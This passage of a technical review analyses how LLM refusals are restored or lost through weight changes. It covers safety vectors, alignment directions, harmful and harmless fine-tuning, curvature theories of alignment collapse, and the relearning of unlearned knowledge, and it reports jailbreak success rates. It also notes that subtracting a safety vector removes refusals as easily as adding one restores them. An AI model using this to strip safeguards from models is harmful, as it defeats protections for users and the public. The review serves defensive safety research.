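So far the movement has mostly been back towards an earlier model. Jain and colleagues also continued beyond one. In their invented-language experiments, they moved from the instruction-tuned weights W_IT along the change ΔW that safety tuning had made:

W(α) = W_IT + α·ΔW

Here α = 0 is the model before safety tuning and α = 1 is the model after it. The tests covered values up to 1.5. For models safety-tuned on written examples, raising α above 1 made jailbreaks less successful with little loss on safe prompts. Models trained by direct preference optimization or unlearning did not benefit in the same way.

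Those two methods had already produced models that were harder to jailbreak. One jailbreak, which combined a safe task with an unsafe one, worked 88.1% of the time on the model trained on written examples, 31.5% after preference optimization and 27.1% after unlearning. Jain and colleagues also added the ΔW from a stronger method to the model trained on written examples. This too reduced jailbreak success while preserving performance on safe prompts, so a safety vector from one training method could improve a model trained by another.

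Their analysis of the layers explains why safe prompts were hardly affected. If a is the input to a layer, the layer's output along the line is

W(α)·a = W_IT·a + α·ΔW·a

Jain and colleagues found that, in the layers they studied, ΔW·a was close to zero for safe prompts and much larger for unsafe ones. Changing α therefore changes responses to unsafe prompts but has little effect on responses to safe prompts. If this held throughout a model, the loss on safe prompts would be nearly flat along the whole line, with no barrier. Successful jailbreaks produced inputs to these layers that resembled those from safe prompts, so ΔW barely acted on them.

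This is the clearest account of how a safety vector could work without harming other abilities, but the network had only about three million weights and a very simple form of refusal. Jain and colleagues also went past the chat model to α = 1.5 with Llama 2, and the gap between the model's internal responses to safe and unsafe requests kept growing. They had no instruction-tuned version without safety training, so this ΔW mixed safety with everything else that turned Llama 2 into a chat model.

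### Does safety have its own directions?

Repairing a model with safety vectors would be easier if refusals depended on a few identifiable directions in weight space. *AsFT* makes a claim of this kind, reporting that a model keeps refusing when its weights move far along the alignment direction, which runs from an unaligned model to its safety-tuned version, but quickly stops refusing when they move perpendicular to it.

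The claim that the safeguards survive movement along the alignment direction can hold only for less than one full step backwards, or for steps forwards like those Jain tested. A full step backwards by definition gives the unaligned model, which lacks the safeguards.

The claim about moving across the alignment direction also seems to contradict the safety basin, because a random direction is almost exactly perpendicular to any direction chosen beforehand, and Peng and Chen found that substantial random changes leave refusals intact. For Llama-2-7B, *AsFT* reports an average cosine similarity with the alignment direction of 0.0006 for harmful fine-tuning and 0.0085 for random changes. Both are practically perpendicular to it, but only harmful fine-tuning quickly removes refusals, so being perpendicular can't be what makes a change dangerous.

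Weight space has billions of dimensions, and all but one are perpendicular to the alignment direction. Refusals can be very sensitive to changes along a few of these dimensions and insensitive to the rest. Random noise barely moves the weights along those few, whereas harmful fine-tuning changes them mainly in those directions. The narrow basin in *AsFT* and the wide basin can therefore both be accurate, because the narrow one is a slice through one such harmful direction and the wide one is a slice through random directions.

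*AsFT* treats the lower similarity of harmful changes as evidence that alignment has a special structure. That comparison is hard to interpret. The reported 0.0085 is about 700 times the typical cosine for a single random direction in a model of this size, so it probably comes from averaging over much smaller pieces of the model.

The paper's defence adds a penalty to the fine-tuning loss:

L = L_task + λ·‖C⊥·ΔW‖²

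C⊥ keeps the part of the weight change ΔW that is perpendicular to the alignment direction, and λ here sets the strength of the penalty. In a test on Llama-2-7B-Chat with 1,000 training examples, 20% of them harmful, the penalty reduced the share of harmful answers from 46.8% to 6.0%. Accuracy on the fine-tuning task fell from 83.8% to 82.8%. This result doesn't prove the geometric explanation, because if alignment is a single direction, nearly all of any update is perpendicular to it, so the penalty is close to a general limit on how far the weights can move.

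In *Safety Subspaces are Not Distinct*, Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues (2025) tested more directly whether the alignment change contains directions specific to safety. They used five pairs of pretrained and safety-tuned Llama and Qwen models, with 1 to 7 billion weights. For each weight matrix, they ranked the directions of the alignment change by size. They then fine-tuned the safety-tuned models on mathematics or on harmful answers, and kept only the part of each update that lay in the highest-ranked directions. As controls, they repeated this with the same number of directions, either chosen at random from the alignment change or taken from a random matrix.

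Harmful updates were no more concentrated in the alignment directions than useful updates were. The highest-ranked directions affected behaviour more than the controls did, but they increased mathematical ability after training on mathematics and harmfulness after training on harmful answers. Ponkshe and colleagues concluded that these are directions in which a model is sensitive to any training, rather than directions specific to safety.

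They also fine-tuned on a mixture with 20% harmful examples. For Qwen2.5-3B, mathematics accuracy rose from 61% to 73%, and the average harmfulness of its answers rose from 1.47 to 1.99 on a scale from 1 to 5. Keeping the top-ranked half of the alignment directions gave 65% accuracy and a harmfulness of 1.69. Keeping half of the directions from a random matrix gave 64% and 1.57. Neither projection preserved the accuracy gain while removing the added harmfulness. The model's internal responses to useful and harmful prompts also overlapped.

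In both papers, harmful fine-tuning has no special relationship to the alignment direction, but the papers disagree about defences. Ponkshe and colleagues expect any filter based on such directions to reduce skill as much as it reduces harm, whereas *AsFT* reports little loss of skill. One difference is that the *AsFT* penalty acts during training, so the model can still learn the task in another way, while a projection applied afterwards can only remove parts of a finished update.

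The negative result also covers only the subspaces that Ponkshe and colleagues tested. They defined the alignment change as the difference between a pretrained and a chat model, which Bhardwaj had rejected because it mixes safety with helpfulness. The safety vectors in RESTA and LSSF come from harmful fine-tuning instead, and LSSF filters them using the model's responses to harmful requests. Zhou and colleagues state that the resulting subspace is separate from general abilities. Their results support the weaker claim that a correction can be selective enough for one purpose, even if no subspace contains only safety. The filtered vector restored refusals and lowered accuracy by at most one percentage point on two text-classification tasks.

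### One correction for every model

Arazzi, Kembu and colleagues (2026), in *You Snooze, You Lose*, studied whether one safety vector can repair many different models, using adapters for fields such as medicine and law. They trained each adapter twice, once on the field's data alone and once with safety examples mixed in. The difference between the two is the exact correction for that adapter. The corrections for different fields were nearly perpendicular.

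Arazzi and colleagues concluded that no fixed vector can repair every adapter. The inference is plausible but incomplete, because two perpendicular corrections could both restore refusals in the same model. RESTA's single vector helped models trained on five different datasets. The two studies also started from different kinds of model. Bhardwaj repaired a chat model that had partly lost its refusals, while Arazzi and colleagues attached their adapters to pretrained models that had never had any.

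An alternative, neural weight translation, trains separate networks to convert the weights of an unsafe adapter into those of a safe one. Each network compresses the weights into a shorter list of numbers, then expands that list back into a full set of weights. One version of the translator makes small corrections that preserve the adapter's expertise. Another moves adapters towards a common safe region, which restores refusals more strongly but can erase that expertise. A further network sets how the two are blended for each weight matrix.

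The adapters trained without safety data had an average attack success rate of about 70%, compared with 1.4% for their counterparts trained with it. Translation lowered the rate to about 13% and preserved about 88% of the adapters' specialist knowledge. The tests covered Llama, Mistral, Qwen and Gemma models with up to 72 billion weights. The method also worked on 12 of 14 adapters downloaded from a public site, but each base model needs its own translator.

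These are the largest models among the repair experiments here, but the results provide little evidence about loss barriers. The translator maps one adapter directly to another and has no coefficient that moves a model gradually along a straight line. Its success shows that safer weights exist and that a network can find them, regardless of the loss between the two adapters.

### Chosen coefficients and the way back

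Most repair research is meant to find a good model rather than to map the path to it. Bhardwaj used γ = 0.5 for the main results. Farn tested nine mixtures for each model but chose which one to report by its performance on the new skill. The choice of mixture can matter more than the merging formula. For Llama 3 fine-tuned on medical conversations, the selected linear mixture had an attack success rate of 4.1% on the set of 330 harmful requests, while a variant that interpolates along an arc had 24.3%. Since the mixtures were selected without regard to safety, the arc variant's rate may be higher because its selected mixture was closer to the fine-tuned model, not because the arc is a worse path.

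The existing curves show accuracy and harm rates, and accuracy can hide a moderate rise in loss, as it could in Jain's experiments. The repaired models had also mostly lost their refusals through harmless training, and Farn and colleagues list data with harmful content as an open question. A direct test would start from a deliberately harmful model and record the loss on general text at every coefficient from 0 to 1. Computing the vectors in RESTA and LSSF already requires such a model, so the test would take little extra work.

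If that line has no barrier in general loss, then moving along it can remove refusals as smoothly as it restores them, because none of the three barrier measures changes when the two ends are swapped. Subtracting a safety vector is the same as adding it with the sign of γ reversed. A repaired model is therefore no harder to damage again than the evidence on ordinary safety-tuned models would suggest.

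This matters less to a company that runs a fine-tuning service, because it can merge or correct every model after the customer's training ends and before anyone uses it. With open weights, the person who fine-tunes the model decides whether to repair it. So Arazzi and colleagues limit their claims to publishers who carelessly or deliberately left out safety training, and exclude those who train an adapter specifically to defeat the translator.

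## Models that lose refusals after harmless fine-tuning

Most of the models researchers repaired with safety vectors had lost their refusals through training on ordinary material, such as mathematics problems or general instructions. It is easier to explain why harmful fine-tuning removes refusals, because it trains the model to give harmful answers. Harmless fine-tuning minimises only the loss on its own task, which doesn't keep the model inside the safe region but has no obvious tendency to push it out. Random weight changes larger than those made by a typical fine-tuning run leave refusals intact.

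### How often refusals fail

In *When Safety Routing Breaks*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned two chat models on 100 or 5,000 examples from Alpaca, the set of ordinary instructions that Chen also used. They measured attack success on HEx-PHI, Qi's set of 330 harmful instructions.

| Model and training method | Attack success: before, 100 examples, 5,000 examples | MMLU: before, 100 examples, 5,000 examples |
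|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, all weights | 6.2%, 75.4%, 71.2% | 68.6%, 55.0%, 28.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, LoRA | 6.2%, 2.4%, 44.8% | 68.6%, 68.2%, 65.3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, all weights | 7.3%, 63.6%, 57.9% | 74.3%, 69.7%, 50.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, LoRA | 7.3%, 4.5%, 9.1% | 74.3%, 74.2%, 71.7% |

Guo and colleagues describe the damage as specific to safety, but after 100 examples Llama also lost 13.6 points on MMLU, a test of general knowledge. After 5,000 examples, its score was close to the 25% expected from guessing. Qwen fits their description better, since it lost fewer than five points on MMLU while its attack success rate rose by 56 points.

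With LoRA, a hundred harmless examples did no damage in either model. Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026) found a similar result in a control experiment in *Safety Offset Learning*. They trained the same Llama model with LoRA on a hundred Alpaca examples, and its average harmfulness on a scale from 1 to 5 went from 1.01 to 1.00. In their other experiments, refusals weakened when harmless training taught a model to answer requests it would previously have refused.

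LoRA does not guarantee safety, though. *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (2026) reports the results of LoRA training on Dolly, another set of ordinary instructions. After one pass through the data, Llama-3.1-8B scored 0.30 on a harmfulness scale from 0 to 1, and the 14- and 32-billion-weight versions of Qwen2.5 scored 0.20 and 0.22. All three scores were substantially higher than before training, so the problem isn't confined to small models.

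*Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues, 2026) tested four models after each of five passes through five harmless datasets. Harmfulness generally rose during the first two passes and then declined, and both 8-billion-weight models ended close to their original level. Some of the apparent harm came from scoring errors. Models trained on multiple-choice questions sometimes answered dangerous requests with a single letter, and the automatic judge marked many of these replies as unsafe.

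### Which losses fall during harmless training

Harmless training can lower the loss on harmful answers as a side effect. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Secure LLM Fine-Tuning via Safety-Aware Probing*, observed this when they fine-tuned Llama 2 on Alpaca. They also compared the direction in weight space that most quickly improves the task with the direction that makes harmful answers more likely and safe answers less likely. The cosine similarity between the two was above 0.3 in many layers and at many stages of training, whereas it would be near zero for unrelated directions.

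In Huang and colleagues' film-review run, by contrast, the loss on harmful answers rose slightly and the model kept its refusals. The type of data may explain the difference. Fine-tuning on Alpaca trains a model to give a full answer to whatever it is asked, and a harmful answer has the same form, whereas fine-tuning on the film-review data trains it to output a label.

If both losses fall steadily during a run like Wu's, neither has a barrier along the path. As with harmful fine-tuning, a steep rise in the loss on refusals at the edge of the safe region would not keep the model inside it, because the run doesn't minimise that loss.

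### The loss on harmful text before and after

Bach, Nguyen-Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Curvature-Aware Safety Restoration In LLMs Fine-Tuning*, argue that harmless training leaves the loss landscape for harmful text almost unchanged. They fine-tuned six models on Dolly and computed the loss on each test example before and after. On HEx-PHI, the correlation between the two sets of losses ranged from 0.771 for Mistral to 0.995 for Llama 3. It ranged from 0.014 to 0.550 on Dolly and from −0.055 to 0.510 on Alpaca. They concluded that fine-tuning shifts safety behaviour to less influential parts of weight space rather than erasing it.

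A high correlation means that the examples with the highest losses before training still tend to have the highest losses afterwards. It doesn't show whether all the losses moved by the same amount. If three losses fall from 4, 5 and 6 to 2, 3 and 4, the correlation is still 1. In the same study, Qwen2.5-7B had a correlation of 0.994, yet fine-tuning raised its rate of harmful answers from 0% to 24.7%. A high correlation is therefore no evidence that a model still refuses harmful requests.

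HEx-PHI is also a list of requests without answers, so the losses appear to measure how well a model predicts the wording of a dangerous request, not how it replies. The losses are strangely high. The average on harmful text reached 13.11 for one of the original models, whereas assigning equal probability to 150,000 tokens would give a loss of about 11.9. Formatting or padding tokens may have inflated the losses before and after training, which could have inflated the correlation too.

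The second piece of evidence is a map of the loss around each version of Llama 3. Bach and colleagues built two directions from the gradients of the loss, rescaled at random, and computed the loss on a 20-by-20 grid of small steps along them. At each grid point they estimated the Laplacian, which adds up the curvature in the two directions. They then compared the curvature maps before and after fine-tuning:

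difference = (1 − |correlation of the two maps|) × 100%

The difference was 1.46% for harmful text and 20.37% for general text, which correspond to correlations of about 0.985 and 0.796. With LoRA, the training method used in the paper's main experiments, the differences were much larger, at 12.79% and 71.98%. Harmful text still changed less than general text, but the headline figure of 1.46% does not apply to LoRA. The formula also ignores the sign of the correlation, so it would count an inverted map as unchanged.

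Each map covers a two-dimensional slice of a space with eight billion dimensions, uses only 32 text samples and extends 0.01 in each direction. Each map also covers only the area around one of the two models, not the line between them. The loss can have the same shape around both models and still rise between them, so the result doesn't show whether there is a loss barrier. The fine-tuning data was also harmless, and harmful fine-tuning could change the loss landscape for harmful text much more.

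### Restoring refusals with curvature

Bach and colleagues used the curvature to repair the models. Their method tries to raise the loss on harmful text as far as possible while allowing the loss on the fine-tuning task to rise by at most 0.1. The basic update is

Δθ = H⁻¹·∇L_harmful

where ∇L_harmful is the direction that raises the loss on harmful text fastest, and H is the Hessian, the matrix of curvatures of the task loss. Multiplying by H⁻¹ shrinks the update wherever the task loss is sharply curved. Suppose that two directions raise the harmful loss equally fast, but the task loss has a curvature of 100 along one and 1 along the other. The update then moves 100 times as far along the flatter direction, where it does less damage to the task.

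A full Hessian for a language model is too large to compute, so the team updated only the LoRA adapters and estimated the inverse Hessian, H⁻¹, from how the gradient changed over about ten small trial steps. Three rounds of updates gave the following results, with harmful answers measured on 382 AdvBench requests.

| Model | Harmful answers: original, fine-tuned, restored | Loss on Dolly: original, fine-tuned, restored |
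|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 1.4%, 25.5%, 3.0% | 1.9, 1.2, 1.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 0.0%, 24.7%, 1.5% | 3.6, 1.2, 1.4 |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | 0.0%, 21.4%, 0.0% | 2.5, 1.1, 1.3 |

The models kept most of what they had learned from Dolly, but the repair may have undone part of the fine-tuning. Each round also shrinks the adapter's weights by a small fraction. An adapter whose weights are all zero leaves the original safety-tuned model unchanged, so shrinking the weights moves the model back towards the original, much as the safety-vector methods do. For Qwen, the correlation between the original and repaired models' losses on Dolly rose from 0.014 to about 0.46, which is consistent with a partial return.

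The repair was also weaker than it appears in the table. When Bach and colleagues started Llama 3.1's replies with a few words that were not a refusal, the restored model completed 63.0% of them harmfully, compared with 78.4% for the fine-tuned model and 47.4% for the original.

### Why damage might grow as the fourth power of time

Springer, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse*, offer a theory of how training can start in a direction that is harmless for refusals and still end up damaging them. They assume that the safety-tuned model, θ*, is exactly at a minimum of the loss on refusals. The slope there is zero, so after a small change Δ to the weights, that loss rises by approximately

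D ≈ ½·Δᵀ·F·Δ

F is the Fisher information matrix, which in this setting gives the curvature of the refusal loss in every direction. The formula extends the earlier rule for a single direction, ½·c·d², to billions of weights.

Springer and colleagues then assume that the loss on refusals has high curvature, of at least λ, in only a few directions and is almost flat in the rest. If the model moves a distance p within those few directions, the loss rises by about ½·λ·p² or more. Random noise barely moves a model in these directions because there are so few of them, which is consistent with the wide safety basin.

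The same reasoning suggests that training on an unrelated task should be safe. This holds at the start of training under the theory's assumption that the gradient of the task loss, g, is almost perpendicular to the sensitive directions.

The slope changes as the weights move, however. Gradient descent with very small steps moves the weights at velocity −g. If H is again the matrix of curvatures of the task loss, this movement changes the slope at a rate of −H·g, so the velocity changes at a rate of +H·g. After a short time t, the model has moved

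θ(t) − θ* ≈ −t·g + ½·t²·H·g

The term −t·g has almost no component in the sensitive directions, but H·g can have one. If it does, the path bends into those directions and the drift p grows as t². The damage grows as p², and therefore as t⁴, so doubling the training time multiplies the drift by 4 and the damage by 16.

An invented model with two weights shows the mechanism. Let x be a weight that serves the task and s a weight to which refusals are sensitive, both starting at 0. The task loss is −x − 0.1·x·s, and the refusal loss has a curvature of 100 along s. At the start, changing s has no effect on the task loss. As x grows, increasing s begins to lower the task loss as well, so training starts to move s. To leading order:

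| Time | x | s | Change in task loss | Rise in refusal loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.0125 | −0.5 | 0.008 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.05 | −1.0 | 0.125 |
| 2 | 2 | 0.2 | −2.0 | 2.0 |

The task loss falls throughout, so the steep rise in the refusal loss along s does not slow the run. Higher curvature in the refusal loss along s only makes the same drift more damaging. Defences that raise curvature on purpose therefore have to raise it in a loss that the run minimises.

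The damage grows as the fourth power of training time only if the task slope starts perpendicular to the sensitive directions. If the slope already has a component in those directions, the drift grows as t and the damage as t², so doubling the time multiplies the damage by only 4. Springer and colleagues expect this when training directly changes safety behaviour, which would include harmful fine-tuning.

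### Gaps in the proof and the tests

The theory describes continuous gradient descent over a short time. Real training runs take finite steps, usually with an optimizer that rescales the step for each weight, so they can follow a different path. The assumption that the model refuses perfectly at the start matters less because an appendix replaces it with a weaker condition.

A more serious problem is that the proof leaves an error term that grows as t³, which is larger than t⁴ at short times. At t = 0.1, for example, t³ is 0.001 and t⁴ is 0.0001. The proof therefore does not establish growth as t⁴ unless another condition keeps the error small. Any small overlap between the initial slope and the sensitive directions also produces drift proportional to t, which dominates at first. At best, the law holds in a middle period, after the t² term has overtaken this initial drift but before the approximation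 fails.

The experiments test the assumption about curvature but not the law. Springer and colleagues estimated the Fisher matrix for two small models, Qwen3-1.7B and Llama-3.2-3B, using 100 safe answers for each, and found that a few directions accounted for most of the curvature. A matrix built from 100 gradients can have curvature in at most 100 directions, so part of the concentration comes from the method.

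They then fine-tuned both models on seven datasets and calculated an overlap score, Δᵀ·F·Δ, from the final weight change Δ. When they trained all the weights, the score was generally higher for datasets that caused more harm. However, it did not identify one harmful selection of Alpaca examples, and it did not track harmfulness under LoRA. The score measures how far a model has moved in the sensitive directions, but not whether curvature turned its path toward them.

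The paper calls the loss of safety inevitable under its conditions and states that all the fine-tuning runs increased harmfulness, but its results include exceptions. On a scale from 1 to 5, Llama's harmfulness score was 1.11 before training and 1.10 after LoRA training on either dialogue summaries or mathematics problems. Training on the same mathematics problems raised Qwen's score from 1.24 to 3.63.

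Wu and colleagues found substantial cosine similarity between the task and harmful directions, which is evidence against the idea that harmless training starts perpendicular to the high-curvature directions of the refusal loss. The evidence is indirect because they did not compare the task slope with those high-curvature directions. Ponkshe and colleagues raised a related doubt when they extended their search for safety directions to models tuned only on safe answers. The most influential directions again strengthened both useful and harmful training. If refusals and ordinary skills share their sensitive directions, training on a harmless task is likely to move the model along those directions from the first step.

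One result from Guo and colleagues is more favourable to the theory. They fine-tuned Llama 3.1 on the hundred Alpaca examples whose gradients were least similar to those of harmful training, and attack success still reached 52.7%, compared with 76.2% for random examples. Large damage therefore doesn't require strong initial overlap, although low similarity to one harmful gradient doesn't rule out overlap.

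A direct test would record the loss on refusals after every step of a harmless fine-tuning run. On a plot with logarithmic axes, growth as t² would give a line with a slope of 2, and growth as t⁴ a slope of 4. Existing attack success rates can't replace these measurements because they have a ceiling, and Vishnubhotla and colleagues found that they can fall again later in training.

### From recognising harm to refusing

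Guo and colleagues propose that fine-tuning on harmless data leaves a model able to recognise a dangerous request but disrupts the late layers that turn this recognition into a refusal, a step they call routing. To study routing, they gave the chat models extra safety tuning on either 256 or 10,000 refusals, which lowered attack success to 0%, and then fine-tuned them on harmless data.

They measured curvature with a Fisher matrix for each block of weights, using 100 harmful requests paired with refusals. As in Springer's theory, a few directions dominated. The leading direction accounted for 49% of the measured curvature for refusals but 27% for science questions. Yet extra safety tuning reduced the highest curvature about a hundredfold in most layers. After fine-tuning on 100 harmless examples, curvature kept falling in the middle layers but rose 11.2-fold in one part of the last layer,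 compared with about 1.2-fold for science questions.

These changes partly follow from how the team measured curvature. They squared the slope of the log-probability of a given refusal. If p is the probability of that refusal, the slope with respect to the log-odds is 1 − p. Raising p from 90% to 99% therefore cuts the squared slope by a factor of 100, from 0.01 to 0.0001, even if the weights affect the log-odds as before. The Fisher matrix in Springer's theory averages over the model's own possible replies, so it would fall only about ninefold in this example. The test refusals also came from the larger safety-tuning set, so a model tuned on that set would assign them very high probabilities. The later rise in curvature could also result from the lost refusals rather than cause them, although this wouldn't explain why only the last layers became sharper.

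The team also converted the models' internal state after each layer into token scores and compared the highest-scoring refusal word with the highest-scoring compliant word. In the safety-tuned model, the refusal score rose above the compliance score in the late layers. After harmless fine-tuning, the refusal score still rose through the network, but the compliance score rose earlier and stayed higher.

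Guo and colleagues copied internal states from the safety-tuned model into the fine-tuned one to test which layer was responsible for the lost refusals. Copying the state after the last layer restored 96.9% of the refusal word's lead. They treat this as evidence that the last layer causes the failure, but the result would be similar wherever the failure began. After the last layer, the model only normalises the state and converts it into token scores, so copying that state replaces almost everything that determines the next word.

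The evidence that models still recognise harm is stronger. *DataShield* (2026) found that harmful and harmless requests still produced clearly separate internal states after harmless fine-tuning, even though the models had become more likely to comply. In Guo's experiments, ten safety examples brought attack success back to 0% after training on 100 harmless examples, and 50 safety examples were enough after training on 5,000. Without any further training, starting the reply with a phrase such as "I'm sorry" cut attack success from 59.6% to 2.1% for the Llama model tuned on 10,000 refusals, and from 85.7% to 34.9% for the one tuned on 256.

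### Whether both accounts can hold

The two accounts are partly compatible. Springer's theory describes a path through weight space, and Guo's describes what changes in the model's computation. Drift in a few sensitive directions of the late layers could disrupt the routing. Both also require the curvature of the refusal loss to be concentrated in a few directions, which is possible even when all the curvatures are small.

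If damage grows as λ·t⁴, a hundredfold flattening, which divides λ by 100, would delay the predicted damage but not prevent it. The same damage would take about 3.2 (100^¼) times as long. In Guo's experiments, extra safety tuning gave inconsistent protection. After fine-tuning on 100 harmless examples, attacks on Llama succeeded 75.4% of the time with no extra refusals, 85.7% with 256, and 59.6% with 10,000.

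Springer and colleagues attribute the fragility to sharp curvature at the safety-tuned model, but Guo and colleagues find that model comparatively flat and see sharpness return only after harmless training. An 11-fold rise in curvature during a short run would also quickly invalidate an approximation that treats curvature as nearly constant. Because Guo's measure changes with the probability of refusing, it can't establish which account is right. The claim that harm recognition survives doesn't depend on that measure and has independent support, but nobody has yet observed damage growing as t⁴.

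## Unlearned models and the return of removed knowledge

Further training can bring back knowledge that a developer tried to remove, much as it can bring back answers that a model used to refuse. Unlearning is training meant to remove particular knowledge, such as private records, copyrighted books or facts useful for making weapons. A typical method trains the model to do badly on a *forget set*, the examples to remove, while doing well on a *retain set*, the examples to keep. Relearning is the return of the removed knowledge after further training. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) cites tests in which relearning recovered more than 88% of what leading methods had removed.

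Unlearning allows a comparison that isn't available for refusals. Researchers can train a new model from scratch without the forget set. This retrained model never had the knowledge, so it shows how a model behaves when removal is complete. If a loss barrier between the original and the unlearned model protects against relearning, only unlearned models separated from the original by a barrier should resist relearning almost as well as the retrained model.

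### Five hundred unusual aeroplanes

Siddiqui, Weller and colleagues (2025) made this comparison in *From Dormant to Deleted* using image classifiers, which are small enough to retrain. Their main network was a ResNet-18 with about 11 million weights, trained on the 50,000 pictures in the CIFAR-10 training set. The forget set was the 500 least typical of the 5,000 aeroplane pictures. A classifier can recognise an ordinary aeroplane picture without having trained on it, but it has to memorise many of the unusual ones. Accuracy on the unusual pictures therefore shows whether the classifier still retains what it memorised.

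The team applied each unlearning method for 100 passes through the data. They then fine-tuned the resulting model for ten passes on the retain set plus 0, 10 or 100 of the forgotten pictures, and tested it on forgotten pictures left out of this fine-tuning.

Unlearning lowered accuracy on the forgotten pictures to around 50%, close to that of the retrained model. After fine-tuning on the retain set, which contains none of the forgotten pictures, accuracy on them returned to nearly 100% for several methods. The retrained model stayed just below 50% after the same fine-tuning, so the information must have survived in the unlearned weights rather than been learned from the retained pictures.

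One of the methods that failed was SCRUB, which trains a model to give different outputs from the original on the forget set and similar outputs on the rest. A simple privacy test, which uses a model's loss to predict whether a picture was in the training data, had not revealed the failure. For SCRUB, its predictions were right 51.6% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

The fine-tuning minimised only the loss on retained pictures, so a barrier in the loss on forgotten pictures could not have stopped it. The original model also does well on the retained pictures and lies close to many of the unlearned models, so fine-tuning may have moved them back towards it. Consistent with this explanation, less of the forgotten knowledge returned when Siddiqui and colleagues replaced the retained pictures with new ones that the original model had never trained on.

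### Distance and connectivity as predictors

Most unlearning methods move the weights only a little. In *WARP*, Maheri, Cadet and colleagues (2025) attribute this to the penalty for losing accuracy on retained data, combined with small steps and early stopping.

Siddiqui and colleagues measured how far each method moved the weights from the original model, and accuracy along the straight line between the original and unlearned models. SCRUB moved the weights little, and accuracy along the line showed no barrier. Two methods that were more resistant, catastrophic forgetting and L1 Sparse, moved the weights further and did have a barrier. Catastrophic forgetting continues training on retained data while shrinking the weights. L1 Sparse is similar but pushes weights towards exactly zero. There was also a barrier between the original and retrained models.

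The team then designed unlearning methods to separate the two models on purpose:

- *Weight Distortion* adds random noise with a standard deviation of 0.02 to every weight, then fine-tunes on the retain set. For 11 million weights, the noise has a length of about 66.
- *Weight Dist Reg*, short for weight-distance regularisation, minimises the loss on retained data while rewarding Euclidean distance from the original weights.
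- *Connectivity-based fine-tuning* adapts Lubana's method. It minimises the loss on retained data at the new model and raises the loss on both retained and forgotten data at the midpoint of the line back to the original.

Weight Distortion and Weight Dist Reg resisted relearning much better than earlier methods. The table shows CIFAR-10 results for Weight Distortion and catastrophic forgetting after relearning on only the retained images.

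| Method and passes of unlearning | Accuracy on forgotten pictures: before, after relearning | Accuracy on test pictures: before, after relearning |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic forgetting, 1 | 100.0%, 100.0% | 93.8%, 93.7% |
| Catastrophic forgetting, 50 | 60.0%, 82.2% | 90.3%, 93.1% |
| Catastrophic forgetting, 100 | 41.8%, 66.1% | 88.2%, 92.8% |
| Weight Distortion, 1 | 43.5%, 61.1% | 84.5%, 90.1% |
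| Weight Distortion, 100 | 45.8%, 58.6% | 86.0%, 89.6% |

Weight Distortion achieved most of its effect in one pass. But even after 100 passes, relearning raised its accuracy on the forgotten pictures by 13 points, while the retrained model hardly changed. Either some of the memory had survived, or the noise had damaged abilities that helped with these pictures and the fine-tuning repaired them. After relearning, Weight Distortion also scored about four points lower on test pictures than the nearly unchanged network in the first row, and across all the methods, the most resistant had the lowest test accuracy.

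Weight Dist Reg resisted relearning well on Imagenette, a set of larger photographs. Relearning on retained pictures raised SCRUB's accuracy on the forget set from 85.7% to 93.4%, but Weight Dist Reg's accuracy fell from 84.4% to 73.9%. The retrained model scored 63.5% after the same training. On ResNet-34, a network with about twice as many weights, Weight Dist Reg became vulnerable to relearning when the team reused the settings chosen for ResNet-18. The team ran each experiment only once, so small differences between methods mean little.

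### Whether the barrier causes the resistance

Connectivity-based fine-tuning creates a loss barrier directly, and it produced a larger one than the other methods. Yet on CIFAR-10, models trained with it resisted relearning less than those trained with Weight Distortion or Weight Dist Reg. It also moved the weights a relatively short distance. Siddiqui and colleagues concluded that distance predicts resistance more reliably than connectivity does.

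A barrier may still help prevent relearning. Connectivity-based fine-tuning produced models that resisted relearning well on CIFAR-100. On CIFAR-10, it also substantially improved the resistance of models already treated with SCRUB or another unlearning method. These tests can't isolate the barrier's effect, because the training also changed the weights in other ways.

A barrier on the straight line probably offers little protection because relearning doesn't have to follow that line or end at the original weights. In Juneja's and Lubana's experiments, curved paths went around such barriers. Unlearning by catastrophic forgetting also trains the original model on retained data, so the loss on that data probably stays low along the path to the unlearned model. A relearning run could in principle take a similar path back.

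The barrier between the original model and the retrained one is also weak evidence. The two shared only their random starting weights. Frankle's twin networks also shared only their starting weights, and most pairs had a high barrier between them even though both networks had trained on all the data. A second network trained on every CIFAR-10 picture would therefore probably be separated from the original by a barrier too, even though it had learned all 500 aeroplanes.

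Distance can be misleading in the same way. Reordering an unlearned network's neurons produces a copy that is far from the original in weight space, usually with a loss barrier between them, but the copy would relearn the removed knowledge just as quickly.

Maheri and colleagues use changes of this kind as a privacy defence. Someone who has the weights from before and after unlearning can compare them to work out what the developer deleted. WARP obscures the difference by also moving the weights in ways that leave predictions nearly unchanged. It reduced the advantage of attackers who could see the weights by up to 92%. The experiments tested privacy attacks rather than relearning, but they show that a network's weights can move a long way without the network losing its abilities.

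Distance alone therefore does not cause the resistance either. A more plausible explanation is that resistant methods overwrite the weights that store the memorised pictures, which also increases the distance and often creates a barrier. *Distance Is Not Enough* (2026) builds on this idea by scoring an update on how much it concentrates on weights that matter for the forget set and avoids those that matter for the retain set. A small update to the right weights can be more robust than a large update to the wrong ones, even though distance alone would suggest the opposite.

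Researchers could isolate the barrier's effect by making several unlearned models with different barrier heights but equal accuracy and the same distance from the original, then counting the steps each takes to relearn the removed knowledge. If the barrier matters, models with higher barriers should take more steps.

### Barriers between unlearned language models

Cheng and Amiri (2026), in *Understanding Machine Unlearning Through the Lens of Mode Connectivity*, extended the study of barriers to unlearned language models. Most of their comparisons are between two unlearned models made from the same original. Since a good unlearned model must keep some knowledge and lack other knowledge, they define connectivity with two conditions. At every point t on the path from one unlearned model to the other,

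L_retain(t) ≤ (1−t)·L_retain(0) + t·L_retain(1)

L_forget(t) ≥ (1−t)·L_forget(0) + t·L_forget(1)

The first condition is the usual one, that the excess loss on retained data is zero along the straight line between the two models. The second reverses the direction for the forget set, where a barrier is a *drop* in loss. Such a drop means that mixing two unlearned models recovers some of the knowledge removed from both.

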